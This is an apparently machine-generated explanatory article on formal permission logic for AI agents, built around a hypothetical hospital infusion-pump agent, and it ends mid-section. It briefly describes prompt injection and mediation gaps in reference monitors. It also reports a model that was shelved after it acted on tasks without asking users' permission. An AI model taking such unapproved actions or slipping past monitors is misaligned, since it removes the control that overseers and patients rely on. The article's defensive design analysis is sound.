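# Formal permission logic for AI agents: specifying, verifying and explaining when an agent acts, holds, defers or refuses

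## What a permission decision is

Formal permission logic uses exact, machine-readable rules to decide which actions a computer system may carry out on someone's behalf. Engineers have applied such rules to files, programs and shared machines for more than fifty years, but have only recently applied them to AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to produce text of its own. Besides answering, the agent calls tools, which are other programs that change a file, send a payment or adjust a machine's settings. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a company's design for a layer between agents and their tools, argues that these actions are harder to take back than text, because a reader can ignore or correct a wrong sentence, while a refund or a change to a server alters the world. Somebody therefore has to decide, before each call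 takes effect, whether it goes ahead. The rules are formal when they are precise enough for a program to compute that decision, and for a person with the right tools to prove statements about every decision the program can make.

We use an invented example throughout. A hospital runs a "pump agent" that reads a patient's record and can request a new rate for an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set number of millilitres per hour. A nurse must confirm any requested rate above 20 mL/h. This is a soft limit because confirmation can lift it. The hospital wants any request above 40 mL/h refused no matter who confirms it, which makes 40 mL/h a hard limit.

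### The decision as a function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, write the permission decision as a mathematical function. Agentao is a program that sits between a language model and its tools, and its decision function has this form:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T stands for the tools, A for the arguments a tool can receive, Σ (sigma) for the state of the running system, and P for the policy, the written rules that determine the decision on every requested action. The function takes one item of each kind and returns exactly one of three outcomes: permit (the action goes ahead now), hold (the action waits and has no effect meanwhile) or refuse (the action will not happen).

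For the pump agent the action is always "set the rate" and the argument is the requested rate r. The only part of the state that matters is whether the record contains a nurse's confirmation of this very request. The hospital's policy then comes to three lines:

```
permit   if r ≤ 20, or if 20 < r ≤ 40 and a nurse has confirmed
hold     if 20 < r ≤ 40 and no nurse has confirmed
refuse   if r > 40
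```

A request for exactly 20 mL/h goes through because the soft limit applies only above that rate. The limit in the last line is hard because the confirmation does not appear in that line.

Calling this a function means that the same action, policy and state always give the same decision, as Fatmi requires. An investigator can then reproduce last month's decision by rerunning the computation on the original request, with the policy and state of that day. This requires everything that may affect the decision to be an input. If the hospital sets lower limits at night, the time of day is an input. For the same reason, Fatmi advises against network look-ups during the computation. A nurse's approval, for example, is first added to the recorded state, and the program reads it there.

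The decision context consists of the action, its arguments, the recorded state of the world and the record of past events. The program can access only the record, not the patient. If the record attaches a confirmation to the wrong bed, the function still returns the correct value for the recorded facts, even though those facts are wrong.

Records also have gaps. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each mandatory condition as pass, fail or unknown, and allows an action only when all of them pass. A design is fail-closed when missing data or an error can never lead to a permit. In such a design, a pump request with a garbled rate must end in a hold or a refusal.

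A less obvious problem is that the agent's request may not be in the form the rule expects. Suppose the agent requests 0.05 litres per hour, which is 50 mL/h. A program that compares the bare number 0.05 with 20 will permit a rate above the hard limit. Fatmi proposes translating every request into one canonical form before applying any rule, so that differently worded requests with the same effect become identical. Fatmi also states as a lemma that decisions on untranslated requests cannot be deterministic. This claim is too strong, because a function of raw text always gives the same answer to the same text. However, such a function cannot guarantee the same answer to two texts that mean the same thing, which is what matters for the pump.

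### Permit, hold, refuse, and deferring to someone else

At 12 mL/h the pump agent gets a permit, and the rate changes at once. At 30 mL/h it gets a hold, so the pump keeps its old rate until a nurse confirms or a deadline passes. At 60 mL/h it gets a refusal. If the syringe contains a drug for which the hospital has set no limits, the policy defers, which means it hands the decision to the pharmacist on duty and keeps the action on hold in the meantime.

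Deferring thus means holding an action for someone else to decide. The nurse and the pharmacist are both approvers, people with the authority to decide a held action. The policy already specifies what happens if the nurse says yes, but it has no answer for the unlisted drug, so the pharmacist has to supply one.

While the request waits, a hold has no effect on the pump, just like a refusal. Fatmi's safety condition is also the same for both, since it requires that the action not execute on any outcome other than a permit. After a refusal, the agent has to find another way or report that it failed, whereas after a hold it has to wait for somebody on the ward to check the request. A system with only permit and refuse could be just as safe, but the hospital would then have to choose between blocking every rate above 20 mL/h and doing without the nurse's check.

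Designers have not agreed on names for these outcomes, and one of the names is a trap.

| Outcome | Jin and colleagues | Fatmi | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| permit | ALLOW | PERMIT | ALLOW |
| hold | PROMPT | DEFER | HOLD |
| defer | no separate outcome | no separate outcome | ESCALATE |
| refuse | DENY | DENY | DENY |

Fatmi's DEFER covers any suspension, including one that waits for a new fact and needs no one's decision. Similar labels can also stand for different behavior. In Agentao, the user's approval releases the call, whereas in Faramesh an approval only changes the recorded state, and the function then runs again and may still return a refusal. Wang and colleagues attach a wake condition, a deadline and an expiry rule to every HOLD, while their ESCALATE identifies an authorized person or body and blocks the action until there is a new decision. Even their ALLOW is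 not a full permit, because the system must still reserve what the action needs and check that its information is current before the action runs. A later section covers held actions from request to expiry.

### Policy, policy engine and monitor

A policy is a text and cannot block an action by itself. The policy engine is the program that computes a single decision from the policy's rules and the decision context. The monitor sits between the agent and the world and passes on only the actions the engine permits.

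In Agentao, the model first proposes a tool call. The surrounding program converts the proposal to a standard form with a stable identifier, rejecting it if it is malformed. The engine computes the decision, and the program logs it before any tool runs. On ALLOW, the call joins those that will execute. On PROMPT, the program asks the host application, and the call executes only if the host approves. On DENY, the model receives a message that the call did not go through, so that it can plan its next step.

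Some other controls resemble permission decisions but serve different purposes. Jin and colleagues let an operator hide tools from the model, which reduces what it can request, but they rely on the permission engine for enforcement. Fatmi describes identity systems as governing who may act, not whether a particular action should run. For example, the pump agent's account may well have the right to set rates, but that does not determine whether the agent may set this pump to 60 mL/h tonight.

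The idea of the monitor comes from military computing. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The concern was a user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program, because a barrier around the machine does not stop someone already inside. An AI agent with working credentials is in much the same position. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized kinds of reference.

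Anderson required that the system invoke the mechanism every time, that no one be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. A mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small. Nobody has grounds for certifying the system unless the mechanism can be shown to work in all cases.

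One machine in the study, the HIS 635, met none of these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, which acted on the user's behalf and did most of its work with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always happen. GCOS III could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and several teams of testers had already broken into it. The pump agent's monitor could fail in the same ways if a maintenance program had its own connection to the pump, or if the policy file were in a folder that the agent could write to. A monitor that consults a second language model would also fail the size requirement, because no one can analyse such a model exhaustively.

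Complete mediation, the condition that every action with an effect passes through the monitor, is harder to demonstrate than to require. In Fatmi's design, the monitor signs each permit, and the tools reject any call without a valid signature for that exact action. In a test on a single workstation, all 10,000 calls sent directly to a tool failed. However, Fatmi also reports a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, where coverage is one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid signed permit. By that definition, seven attempts in 10,000 executed without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced by the test program, but this does not explain why any of them executed. Even perfect coverage would be evidence only about the tools in the test.

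The reference monitor also depends on Anderson's assumptions that the system identifies its users correctly, the hardware works and communications are secure. A monitor on the ward can require a nurse's confirmation, but it relies on the login to establish that the person who pressed the button is a nurse.

### A trained refusal and an enforced one

A hospital could instead leave the decision to the language model. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a model takes account of far more of the situation than a three-line policy does. But training only makes refusal more likely. The model's output depends on all the text it is given, some of which may come from strangers. A document can contain an instruction to ignore earlier orders, an attack known as prompt injection. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the model as an unreliable component that outsiders can manipulate,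 and they do not accept instructions in ordinary language as a security boundary.

If a hypothetical model requests one in every 1,000 rate changes above 40 mL/h that it should not make, about ten requests reach the pump over 10,000 such occasions. An attacker will look for wording that works rather than pick occasions at random. If a monitor meets Anderson's requirements and applies the policy correctly, none of these requests takes effect, whatever text led the model to make them.

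More testing does not turn the tendency into a rule. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", who were hired to break into systems. Their successes reveal flaws, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which, according to the Reuters text in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up when a task meets friction. Training has to balance the two within one set of dispositions, whereas a developer with a monitor in place can encourage persistence and still keep the pump below 40 mL/h.

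The enforced refusal, however, covers only what the policy mentions. If a patient needs 5 mL/h and the agent requests 19, the monitor permits the request because it is below the limit. Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee for Agentao, and Fatmi explicitly leaves the correctness of the agent's intentions out of scope. Below the limits, the patient depends on the model's judgment, so training still matters. OpenAI appears to want both training and enforcement for its always-on agents. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a model "built to understand what you mean" alongside rules that users set and a separate check before the agent acts.

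### Is the policy right, does the engine follow it, do people understand the result?

An accident can still happen when the monitor is in the right place. Someone may have typed 200 for the soft limit instead of 20, in which case the engine applies the policy as written and every request up to 40 mL/h goes through without going to a nurse. Or the policy may be right, but the engine compares litres with millilitres. Or the policy and engine may both be right, but a nurse sees "held" on the screen and thinks the pump has stopped, when it is still running at the old rate.

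Evidence on one of these questions does not carry over to the others. A proof that the engine computes exactly what the policy prescribes is of little use if the policy contains the wrong number. Anderson already separated these two questions by requiring, for certification, a proof that the model of the system was secure and then a demonstration that the working system corresponded to the model. Whether anyone understood the reason for a decision mattered less in that setting, because the monitor's answer went to a program and the protection worked either way. It matters more with a hold, which makes a person part of the mechanism. The nurse who confirms 30 mL/h has to know what she is confirming, for which patient, and what the pump will do if she does nothing.

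## Writing down what an agent may, must and must not do

The hospital's three-line policy sets a decision for every rate the pump agent can request, but it covers little else. It has no line for a request to silence the pump's alarm, for what the agent must do if the rate goes above 40 mL/h in some other way, or for a clash with a doctor's order. Whoever adds those lines needs to know what follows from a set of rules, including any unintended consequences. Deontic logic studies what follows from statements that use notions such as "must", "may" and "forbidden". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright launched its modern symbolic form in 1951.

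### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes standard deontic logic as the most cited and studied system. It adds one symbol, O, to ordinary logic. O(p) means that p is obligatory, where p is a statement such as "the rate stays at or below 40 mL/h". With ¬ for "not", the other two notions follow by definition:

```
a is permitted:   P(a) = ¬O(¬a)
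a is forbidden:   O(¬a)
```

If a is "the agent sets the rate to 60", the hard limit can be written as O(¬a). The agent is then not permitted to set the rate to 60, because P(a) is the negation of O(¬a). Setting the rate to 12 is neither obligatory nor forbidden, so it is optional.

Three principles govern O. The arrow means "if ... then".

```
K     O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))
NC    O(p) → ¬O(¬p)
NEC   if p is provable, then O(p) is provable
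```

K makes q obligatory whenever p and p → q are both obligatory. NC rules out conflicts in which something is both obligatory and forbidden. NEC makes every logical truth obligatory, which sounds odd, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it mostly as a technical convenience. Much of what follows relies on a rule derived from K and NEC: if q follows logically from p, then O(q) follows from O(p). If p → q is provable, then O(p → q) is provable by NEC, and O(p) → O(q) follows by K.

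We can interpret the formulas by classifying each possible course of events, or case, as acceptable or not. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable case, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one. NC requires only that there be an acceptable case. O(p) can be true while p is false because the actual case may not be acceptable.

### An action that no rule mentions

Suppose the pump agent asks to silence the alarm, and every rule in the policy is about rates. The request is allowed under weak permission, which requires only that no rule forbids it, but not under strong permission, which requires a rule that permits it. A policy writer chooses between them by setting the policy to default permit or default refuse.

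The standard system does not choose between weak and strong permission, although its formula P(a) = ¬O(¬a) looks like weak permission. Rules about rates imply neither that silencing the alarm is forbidden nor that it is not forbidden. In the logic, one of the two must be true, but the rules don't determine which. Default permit therefore requires adding a step to the policy engine that infers "there is no prohibition" from "no rule yields a prohibition". Strong permission requires adding a separate permission symbol, because an action can then lack a prohibition and still not be permitted.

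If the writer forgets to forbid something under default permit, the omission may be discovered only when a patient is harmed, whereas forgetting to permit something under default refuse means the agent fails at a task and someone complains. Forgotten prohibitions are very likely when an agent can combine its tools in ways nobody listed. The hospital can also defer unlisted requests to a pharmacist, as it already does for drugs without limits.

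### Permission to do one thing or another

A nurse who reads "the agent may pause the infusion or lower the rate" will assume that the agent may do either. In the standard system, P(a ∨ b), where ∨ means "or", guarantees only that at least one of the two is permitted. Adding the principle that P(a ∨ b) implies both P(a) and P(b), known as free choice permission, would capture the nurse's reading, but it has unacceptable consequences, as the following derivation shows. Let a be "set the rate to 12" and b be "set the rate to 60".

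```
1   a → (a ∨ b)                     ordinary logic
2   ¬(a ∨ b) → ¬a                   from 1, reversing the conditional
3   O(¬(a ∨ b)) → O(¬a)             from 2, by the rule proved above
4   ¬O(¬a) → ¬O(¬(a ∨ b))           from 3, reversing the conditional
5   P(a) → P(a ∨ b)                 from 4, by the definition of P
6   P(a ∨ b) → P(a) and P(b)        the added principle
7   P(a) → P(b)                     from 5 and 6
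```

Permission for 12 mL/h implies permission for 60 mL/h. The derivation works for any b, so if the agent is permitted to do even one thing, nothing is prohibited. If b is a contradiction, line 7 contradicts NEC, which makes the denial of every contradiction obligatory, and the whole system becomes inconsistent.

Line 5 sounds wrong even by itself. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) illustrates this with a child who may eat an apple and therefore, by line 5, may eat an apple or drink alcohol. Logicians call this Ross's paradox. It does little harm in the standard system, where a permitted "or" implies very little. Line 6 makes it imply much more, so the two lines cannot both be accepted.

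One solution is to drop line 5. Shi reports a 1979 definition by Johan van Benthem that uses a marker d for "all demands are met". An action is permitted if d holds in every possible case in which the action occurs. Permission for "a or b" then implies permission for each, and permission for a no longer implies permission for "a or b". Shi calls this strong permission as well, although it concerns every way of performing an action, not whether a rule mentions it. The drawback is that permission now passes down to all special cases. If the agent may lower the rate, it may also lower the rate while silencing the alarm, so a writer who adopts this reading has to describe actions narrowly. It is easier to keep "or" out of permissions and give each action its own line.

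### Duties that begin with a violation

Suppose a maintenance program with its own connection to the pump raises the rate to 60. The hard limit has failed, but the hospital still needs rules for what happens next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* names Roderick Chisholm, in 1963, as one of the first philosophers to see the difficulty with such rules. His example has four sentences, which are adapted to the pump as follows.

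| Chisholm's example | The pump | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | The rate ought to stay at or below 40. | O(g) |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | It ought to be that if the rate stays there, the alarm stays silent. | O(g → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | If the rate does not stay there, the alarm ought not to stay silent. | ¬g → O(¬t) |
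| He does not go. | The rate is at 60. | ¬g |

In the standard system, these four sentences contradict each other, even though any ward could adopt the first three together and the fourth only records an accident. The first two imply O(t) by K, so the alarm must stay silent, but the last two imply O(¬t), so it must sound. NC rules out having both obligations.

Rewriting the formulas does not help much, because either of the two obvious changes makes one of the four sentences redundant. The third sentence could become O(¬g → ¬t), in the style of the second. But that formula follows from O(g) alone, so the alarm rule would add nothing to the rate limit, although nobody would think the rule a consequence of the limit. O(g) also implies O(¬g → x) for any x, including "if the rate is above 40, double it". The second sentence could instead become g → O(t), in the style of the third, but this follows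 from the fact that the rate is at 60.

Dropping NC is worse because the conflict between O(t) and O(¬t) remains, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a single such conflict makes everything obligatory. O(t) implies O(¬t → x) for any x, and K combines this with O(¬t) to give O(x), so the agent would have a duty both to stop the infusion and to triple it.

The trouble is that the rate is at or below 40 in every acceptable case, so those cases contain no information about what to do at 60. A conditional obligation O(B/A) supplies it by requiring B in the best of the cases where A holds, however bad they all are. José Carmo and Andrew Jones built a detailed system on this idea in 2002. In their system, O(B/A) means that wherever A is a fixed fact, B is obligatory if it is possible. The first three sentences become O(g/⊤), O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g), where ⊤ stands for any logical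 truth. No contradiction follows, and none of the sentences is redundant.

Carmo and Jones then derive two sorts of duty. The ideal duty is to keep the rate within the limit and the alarm silent. The actual duty is to sound the alarm, since the rate is fixed at 60 for the moment but the alarm can still either sound or not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" has only one meaning here, that the two duties merely hold at different times, and that the system does not settle which of them should guide action. This complaint is fair for ordinary language, but the designer of a pump agent can stipulate that the agent acts on the actual duty and logs the ideal one, so that the hospital can see that a violation took place.

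### Rules that conflict

A doctor orders 50 mL/h, and another hospital rule obliges the agent to carry out doctors' orders. The agent is now obliged both to set 50 and not to set it. Unlike in the alarm case, nobody has violated anything yet. NC turns this ordinary clash between rules into a contradiction, from which every statement follows in classical logic. The standard system is useful for detecting that the rules clash, but not for determining what the agent should do while they clash.

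The usual answer is to rank the rules and make them defeasible, so that each rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it. The reasoner collects all rules whose conditions are met, discards any that a higher-ranking one contradicts, and draws conclusions from the rest. If the hard limit ranks above the duty to carry out orders, the reasoner concludes only that the agent must not set 50. If neither rule outranks the other, it draws neither conclusion, and a fail-closed engine does not permit the request.

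In such reasoning, a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion, which never happens in the standard system. At 30 mL/h, only the rule against rates above 20 mL/h applies, so the rate is prohibited. Once a nurse confirms, a higher-ranked exception also applies, and the prohibition no longer follows. The next section covers the priority schemes that policy engines use.

Priorities are the wrong tool for the alarm, because an exception removes the duty it overrides. If the writer enters "rate above 40, so sound the alarm" as an exception to the limit, the alarm will sound, but the limit will no longer apply once the rate passes 40, so the log will contain no violation. A duty to sound the alarm that begins when the limit is broken leaves the limit in force, so the breach still counts as a violation.

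### Holding: a prohibition that someone can lift

None of these symbols means "hold". Every action is obligatory, optional or forbidden, and a request for 30 mL/h without a confirmation is forbidden, just as a request for 60 mL/h is. The difference is that a nurse can make the 30 mL/h request permitted, while nobody on the ward can do that for 60 mL/h.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld described this ability in 1913 under the name of a power, by which he meant a person's ability to change legal relations by an act of their own. Someone who signs a contract or a will exercises a power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists power among the notions that deontic logic studies, but O and P cannot express it, since they describe which duties exist and not who can change them. With r for "the rate rises to the requested value", the two limits come out like this:

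```
soft limit, not confirmed:   O(¬r), and an approver has the power to bring about P(r)
hard limit:                  O(¬r), and no approver has that power
```

A deadline limits the power. Once it passes, the nurse can no longer bring about P(r), and the hold becomes a refusal. The hard limit is hard only for approvers, because whoever may edit the policy still has the power to change the limit.

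Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalized such powers in 1996, mainly using conditionals of the form "in this institution, A counts as B". In our hospital, a nurse's confirmation counts as a permission for that one request. Jones and Sergot distinguish power from permission and from practical ability. A visitor at an unlocked screen can press the button, but his press should not count as a confirmation. A nurse whom the hospital has told not to confirm changes for her own relatives may still have the power to do so. If she confirms one, the pump has a valid permission, even though she has broken a rule. The policy writer could instead decide that such a confirmation is void, but a policy that records only "confirmed: yes" cannot express this decision.

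The policy engine still treats the confirmation as one more input, as in the three-line policy, and reaches the same decisions. Thinking of the confirmation as a power helps the person checking the policy, because it prompts them to ask who holds that power and whether the holder can pass it on. If the pump agent can produce a confirmation itself, or get another program to produce one, the soft limit does not restrain it.

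### What one agent can promise when others also act

So far an action has either led to an outcome or not, but the outcome often depends on what others do as well. Shi describes a factory that shares a river with a smaller one upstream. The smaller factory can dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100. If the large factory dumps 20 grams, the fish survive whatever the smaller one does, so the action *ensures* their survival. If it dumps 60, they survive only if the smaller one dumps no more than 40, so the action *admits of* their survival. A regulation that permits any amount "as long as the fish is not killed" could therefore allow the large factory up to 40 grams if its action must ensure survival, or up to 100 if it need only admit of survival.

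Shi therefore distinguishes four kinds of permission. A strong permission covers every action that ensures an outcome, or every action that admits of it, meaning that the outcome remains possible. A weak permission guarantees only that at least one such action is permitted. If a contract obliges the factory to dump at least 30 grams, the factory has a weak permission to ensure that the fish survive, for example by dumping 35. If the minimum is 50 grams, its permitted actions can leave survival possible but cannot ensure it. Shi proves that none of the four permissions can be defined in terms of the others, although ensuring and admitting coincide when there is only one agent and each action has exactly one result. A program can check these permissions in time proportional to the size of the formula multiplied by the size of the model, so checking takes little compute.

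If a patient has two pumps, each controlled by its own agent, the rule "Any rate as long as the total stays at or below 40" is ambiguous in the same way as the factory example. If the second pump can deliver up to 15 mL/h, the cautious reading limits the first to 25 mL/h, while the generous reading allows up to 40. A policy writer who wants the cautious reading should set the first pump's limit at 25 explicitly.

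### Checking the obligations of a self-driving car

The most worked-out example of such reasoning in machines is for self-driving cars. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty that derives duties by comparing possible futures, each of which has a numerical value. One action beats another if it does better whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no other action beats it. The car ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A. Permission is again the dual of duty, so the car may ensure A if it has no duty to ensure ¬A.

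Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain this permission as the ability to ensure A without violating an obligation, but their definition is weaker. It requires only that at least one optimal action leaves A possible, which is Shi's weak permission to admit. A car can therefore have "permission" to reach an exit that other drivers may block.

They apply the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. One rule, that right-of-way is given and not taken, works much like a hold, since the car must not proceed until others let it. Their first formula obliges the car to see to it that either it does not proceed or everyone has given way. If the car is skidding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, only the second option remains, so the car acquires a duty to make everyone else give way. They call this unreasonable and substitute "if right-of-way is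 not granted, do not proceed". But in ordinary logic that conditional is equivalent to "granted, or not proceeding", so by their own theorem it still leads to a duty to obtain the grant. A conditional obligation not to proceed, given that there is no grant, avoids the problem. The same problem arises if the soft limit is written as "either the rate does not rise or a nurse has confirmed". If the rate is already rising, the pump agent would have a duty to get the nurse to confirm.

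The Mobileye rules also do not make a car responsible for accidents between two other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read this as permission to refrain from refraining from facilitating such an accident, for instance by braking repeatedly. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so the rules would let a car facilitate a crash between others. Mobileye could answer that "not responsible" was never meant as a permission, but writing the rule as a formula still requires someone to specify whether it is one.

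Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, and used it on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. It found that the car has a duty to avoid collisions only in the state where it has given up merging. In the other states, a reckless driver can hit the car whatever it does, and Horty's logic imposes no duty that an agent cannot fulfil alone. They then changed the model so that the other driver avoids collisions unless that driver is aggressive while the car refuses to yield. When they gave yielding a large enough weight, the car had a duty at the highway entry not to collide in the next step. In the same model, a preference for defensive driving removed an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early. Other weights permitted the car to drive aggressively and removed its duty not to collide.

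The checker therefore shows which duties an engineer's numbers imply, and some of them will be surprising. It does not establish that the car fulfils those duties, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress. The evidence also comes from only one small model.

### Do engineers need any of this?

Many engineers would say that specifying an agent's permissions and duties doesn't require a special logic of "ought". They already specify systems in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and mature tools exist for checking it. The rule "Always, if the rate rises above 20, a nurse has confirmed it" contains no "ought". If the monitor enforces that rule, there will be no violations to reason about.

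Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, reply that in temporal logic "always p" implies p, but agents sometimes break their obligations. If we write a duty as "always p" and p turns out false, the two statements contradict each other, so any instruction about what to do next follows from them. Their example is a car stuck behind a slower one on a two-lane road. It ought to stay in its lane, but if it pulls out anyway, it ought to get back within two time steps. Horty's logic derives this new duty from the values of the possible futures, whereas in temporal logic a person has to add it by hand.

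The reply is correct about violations but overstates the benefit of the derivation. Somebody had to assign those values by hand too, and an auditor will find a written rule easier to check than a table of weights. Temporal logic can also represent violations if the model includes a marker for them. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger had already reduced obligation to necessity with a marker d, which is true when all demands are met. On their definition, p is obligatory if, necessarily, p holds whenever d is true. Shi similarly records in each state which agents arrived there through permitted actions, and uses this record to translate all four permissions into a temporal logic of what groups of agents can achieve.

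So engineers can keep their tools, provided that the model separates what happens from what ought to happen. Plain temporal logic is enough for rules that the monitor enforces on the pump agent, but not for the nurse's duty to answer a held request, because no monitor can make her answer and the hospital needs a rule for when she does not.

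## Combining rules into one decision

The hospital's three-line policy can't contradict itself, because exactly one of its lines fits any requested rate. Once several people write rules, more than one can match. Suppose the pharmacy, the ward and the kidney unit have contributed one rule each:

```
R1   pharmacy      permit   if the rate is within the doctor's order
R2   ward          hold     if the rate is above 20 and no nurse has confirmed
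R3   kidney unit   refuse   if the rate is above 25 and the patient's kidneys are failing
```

The pump agent requests 30 mL/h for a patient with failing kidneys. The doctor has ordered up to 35 mL/h and no nurse has confirmed, so all three rules match. The policy engine needs a combining algorithm, a fixed procedure for turning the results of separate rules into one decision.

| Combining algorithm | Decision at 30 mL/h |
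|---|---|
| most restrictive wins | refuse |
| first match, in the order R1, R2, R3 | permit |
| first match, in the order R2, R3, R1 | hold |
| permit-overrides (any permit wins) | permit |

The same three rules can thus produce any of the three decisions. Permit-overrides is reasonable when any one of several people, such as the co-owners of a document, may grant access, but here it lets a doctor's order cancel the kidney unit's rule. First match is easy to follow on a short list, but on a long one a broad permit near the top disables every restriction below it, and the person who adds the permit may not have read those restrictions.

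### Most restrictive wins, and what it costs

Put the decisions in the order permit < hold < refuse. For a set of rules S, let D(S) be the strictest outcome among the rules that match the request, or permit if none matches. Adding a rule r can then only tighten the decision:

```
If r does not match:   D(S ∪ {r}) = D(S)
If r matches:          D(S ∪ {r}) = max(D(S), outcome of r) ≥ D(S)
```

The kidney unit can therefore add a restriction without reading the pharmacy's rules, and the order in which the rules are listed does not affect the decision. The proof covers changes to the rules but not changes to the facts. For example, when a nurse confirms, R2 stops matching, and the decision for a patient with healthy kidneys drops from hold to permit.

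The definition also permits by default, since D is permit when no rule matches. If the hospital refuses by default instead, the first permit rule for a new kind of request loosens the decision, so the guarantee covers only requests that some rule already matches. Expressing that default as a "refuse everything" rule doesn't help, because the maximum would then be refuse for every request.

The larger drawback is that exceptions stop working. Suppose the kidney unit decides that R3 need not apply to patients on dialysis and adds R4, "permit if the patient is on dialysis". R4 has no effect, because R3 still matches and refuse is still the maximum. If the unit ranks R4 above R3, the decision at 30 mL/h becomes a hold, since R2 still applies. But adding a rule has now loosened a decision, and anyone who adds another rule has to know which rules it outranks. The unit could instead add "and the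 patient is not on dialysis" to R3. This makes the condition longer and requires the right to edit R3, but it keeps the guarantee, and a reviewer sees the exception in the rule it weakens. That seems the better choice for a pump.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) describe a related problem in *AGENTCAP*. Their system gives an agent a short-lived token for a tool call only if seven conditions all hold. To send money, for example, the agent must already hold a token for reading the balance, and the recipient must not come solely from untrusted text. Any one condition can block the token, so adding a condition can only tighten the policy. Their analysis tool found that the constraints in their own banking policy interacted to make one capability unreachable.

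### When no rule applies and when a rule fails

The most detailed standard for combining rules is XACML, a policy language from the industry consortium OASIS. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a rule has a target, which describes the requests it concerns, a condition, and an effect, which is either Permit or Deny. The engine returns one of four values:

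- **Permit** or **Deny**, when the rules yield that effect.
- **NotApplicable**, when no rule's target and condition fit the request.
- **Indeterminate**, when the engine could not reach a decision, for example because of an error.

Neither NotApplicable nor Indeterminate contains an answer, but confusing them is dangerous. Suppose a nurse has confirmed the 30 mL/h, so R2 no longer matches, but the laboratory system is down and the engine can't read the patient's kidney status. If the engine treats R3's failure as NotApplicable, only R1 remains, and the pump speeds up for a patient whose kidneys may be failing. The opposite mistake, treating NotApplicable as a failure, would make the system useless, because a rule about alarms would fail on every request about rates.

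XACML also records what a failed rule could have returned, so the engine can ignore errors that could not have changed the decision. If R3 fails, its value is Indeterminate{D}, because it could have returned Deny but not Permit. Under the deny-overrides algorithm, combining Indeterminate{D} with R1's Permit does not give Permit. If a second permit rule fails instead, its value is Indeterminate{P} and the result is still Permit, because the failed rule could only have added another Permit.

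The table applies the standard's main algorithms to R1 and R3. In the first two cases, R1 permits.

| Algorithm | R3 refuses | R3 fails | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| first-applicable, R1 first | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| first-applicable, R3 first | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
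| deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

The last two names are misleading. Deny-unless-permit lets R1's Permit through even when R3 denies, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Permit-unless-deny returns Deny when a rule denies, but returns Permit if the rule that should deny has crashed. OASIS recommends both for the top level of a policy, where the monitor needs a definite answer. For the pump, the safe arrangement is a deny-overrides policy inside a deny-unless-permit policy. If R3 fails, the inner policy returns Indeterminate, and the outer one turns this into Deny.

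XACML's pseudo-code for the combining algorithms is binding, while the English descriptions of them are not. Most of the remaining semantics is in English. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson criticize this as a source of ambiguity and misreading, and they wrote a formal version. The draft of XACML's successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the four values and still has no value for a hold.

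### A missing value under a negation

A value that is merely absent can do more harm than one that causes an error. Suppose the pharmacy adds a rule that permits 30 mL/h if the patient's kidneys are *not* failing, and the record contains no entry for kidneys. In XACML, a comparison with a missing value is false unless the writer asks for something else. The evaluation then runs as follows:

```
kidney status in the record             (none)
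"the kidney status is failing"          false
not "the kidney status is failing"      true
result of the rule                      permit
```

Nobody has examined the patient's kidneys, but the engine permits the rate as if somebody had found them healthy. R3 has the same weakness even though it doesn't contain the word "not", because its comparison is also false and so the prohibition doesn't apply. Every refuse rule works as an implicit negation, since the engine permits an action only if the rule does not match.

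The remedy is a third truth value, unknown. XACML's setting MustBePresent has this effect, because a missing value then leads to Indeterminate instead of false. The usual rules for calculating with unknown values are short:

```
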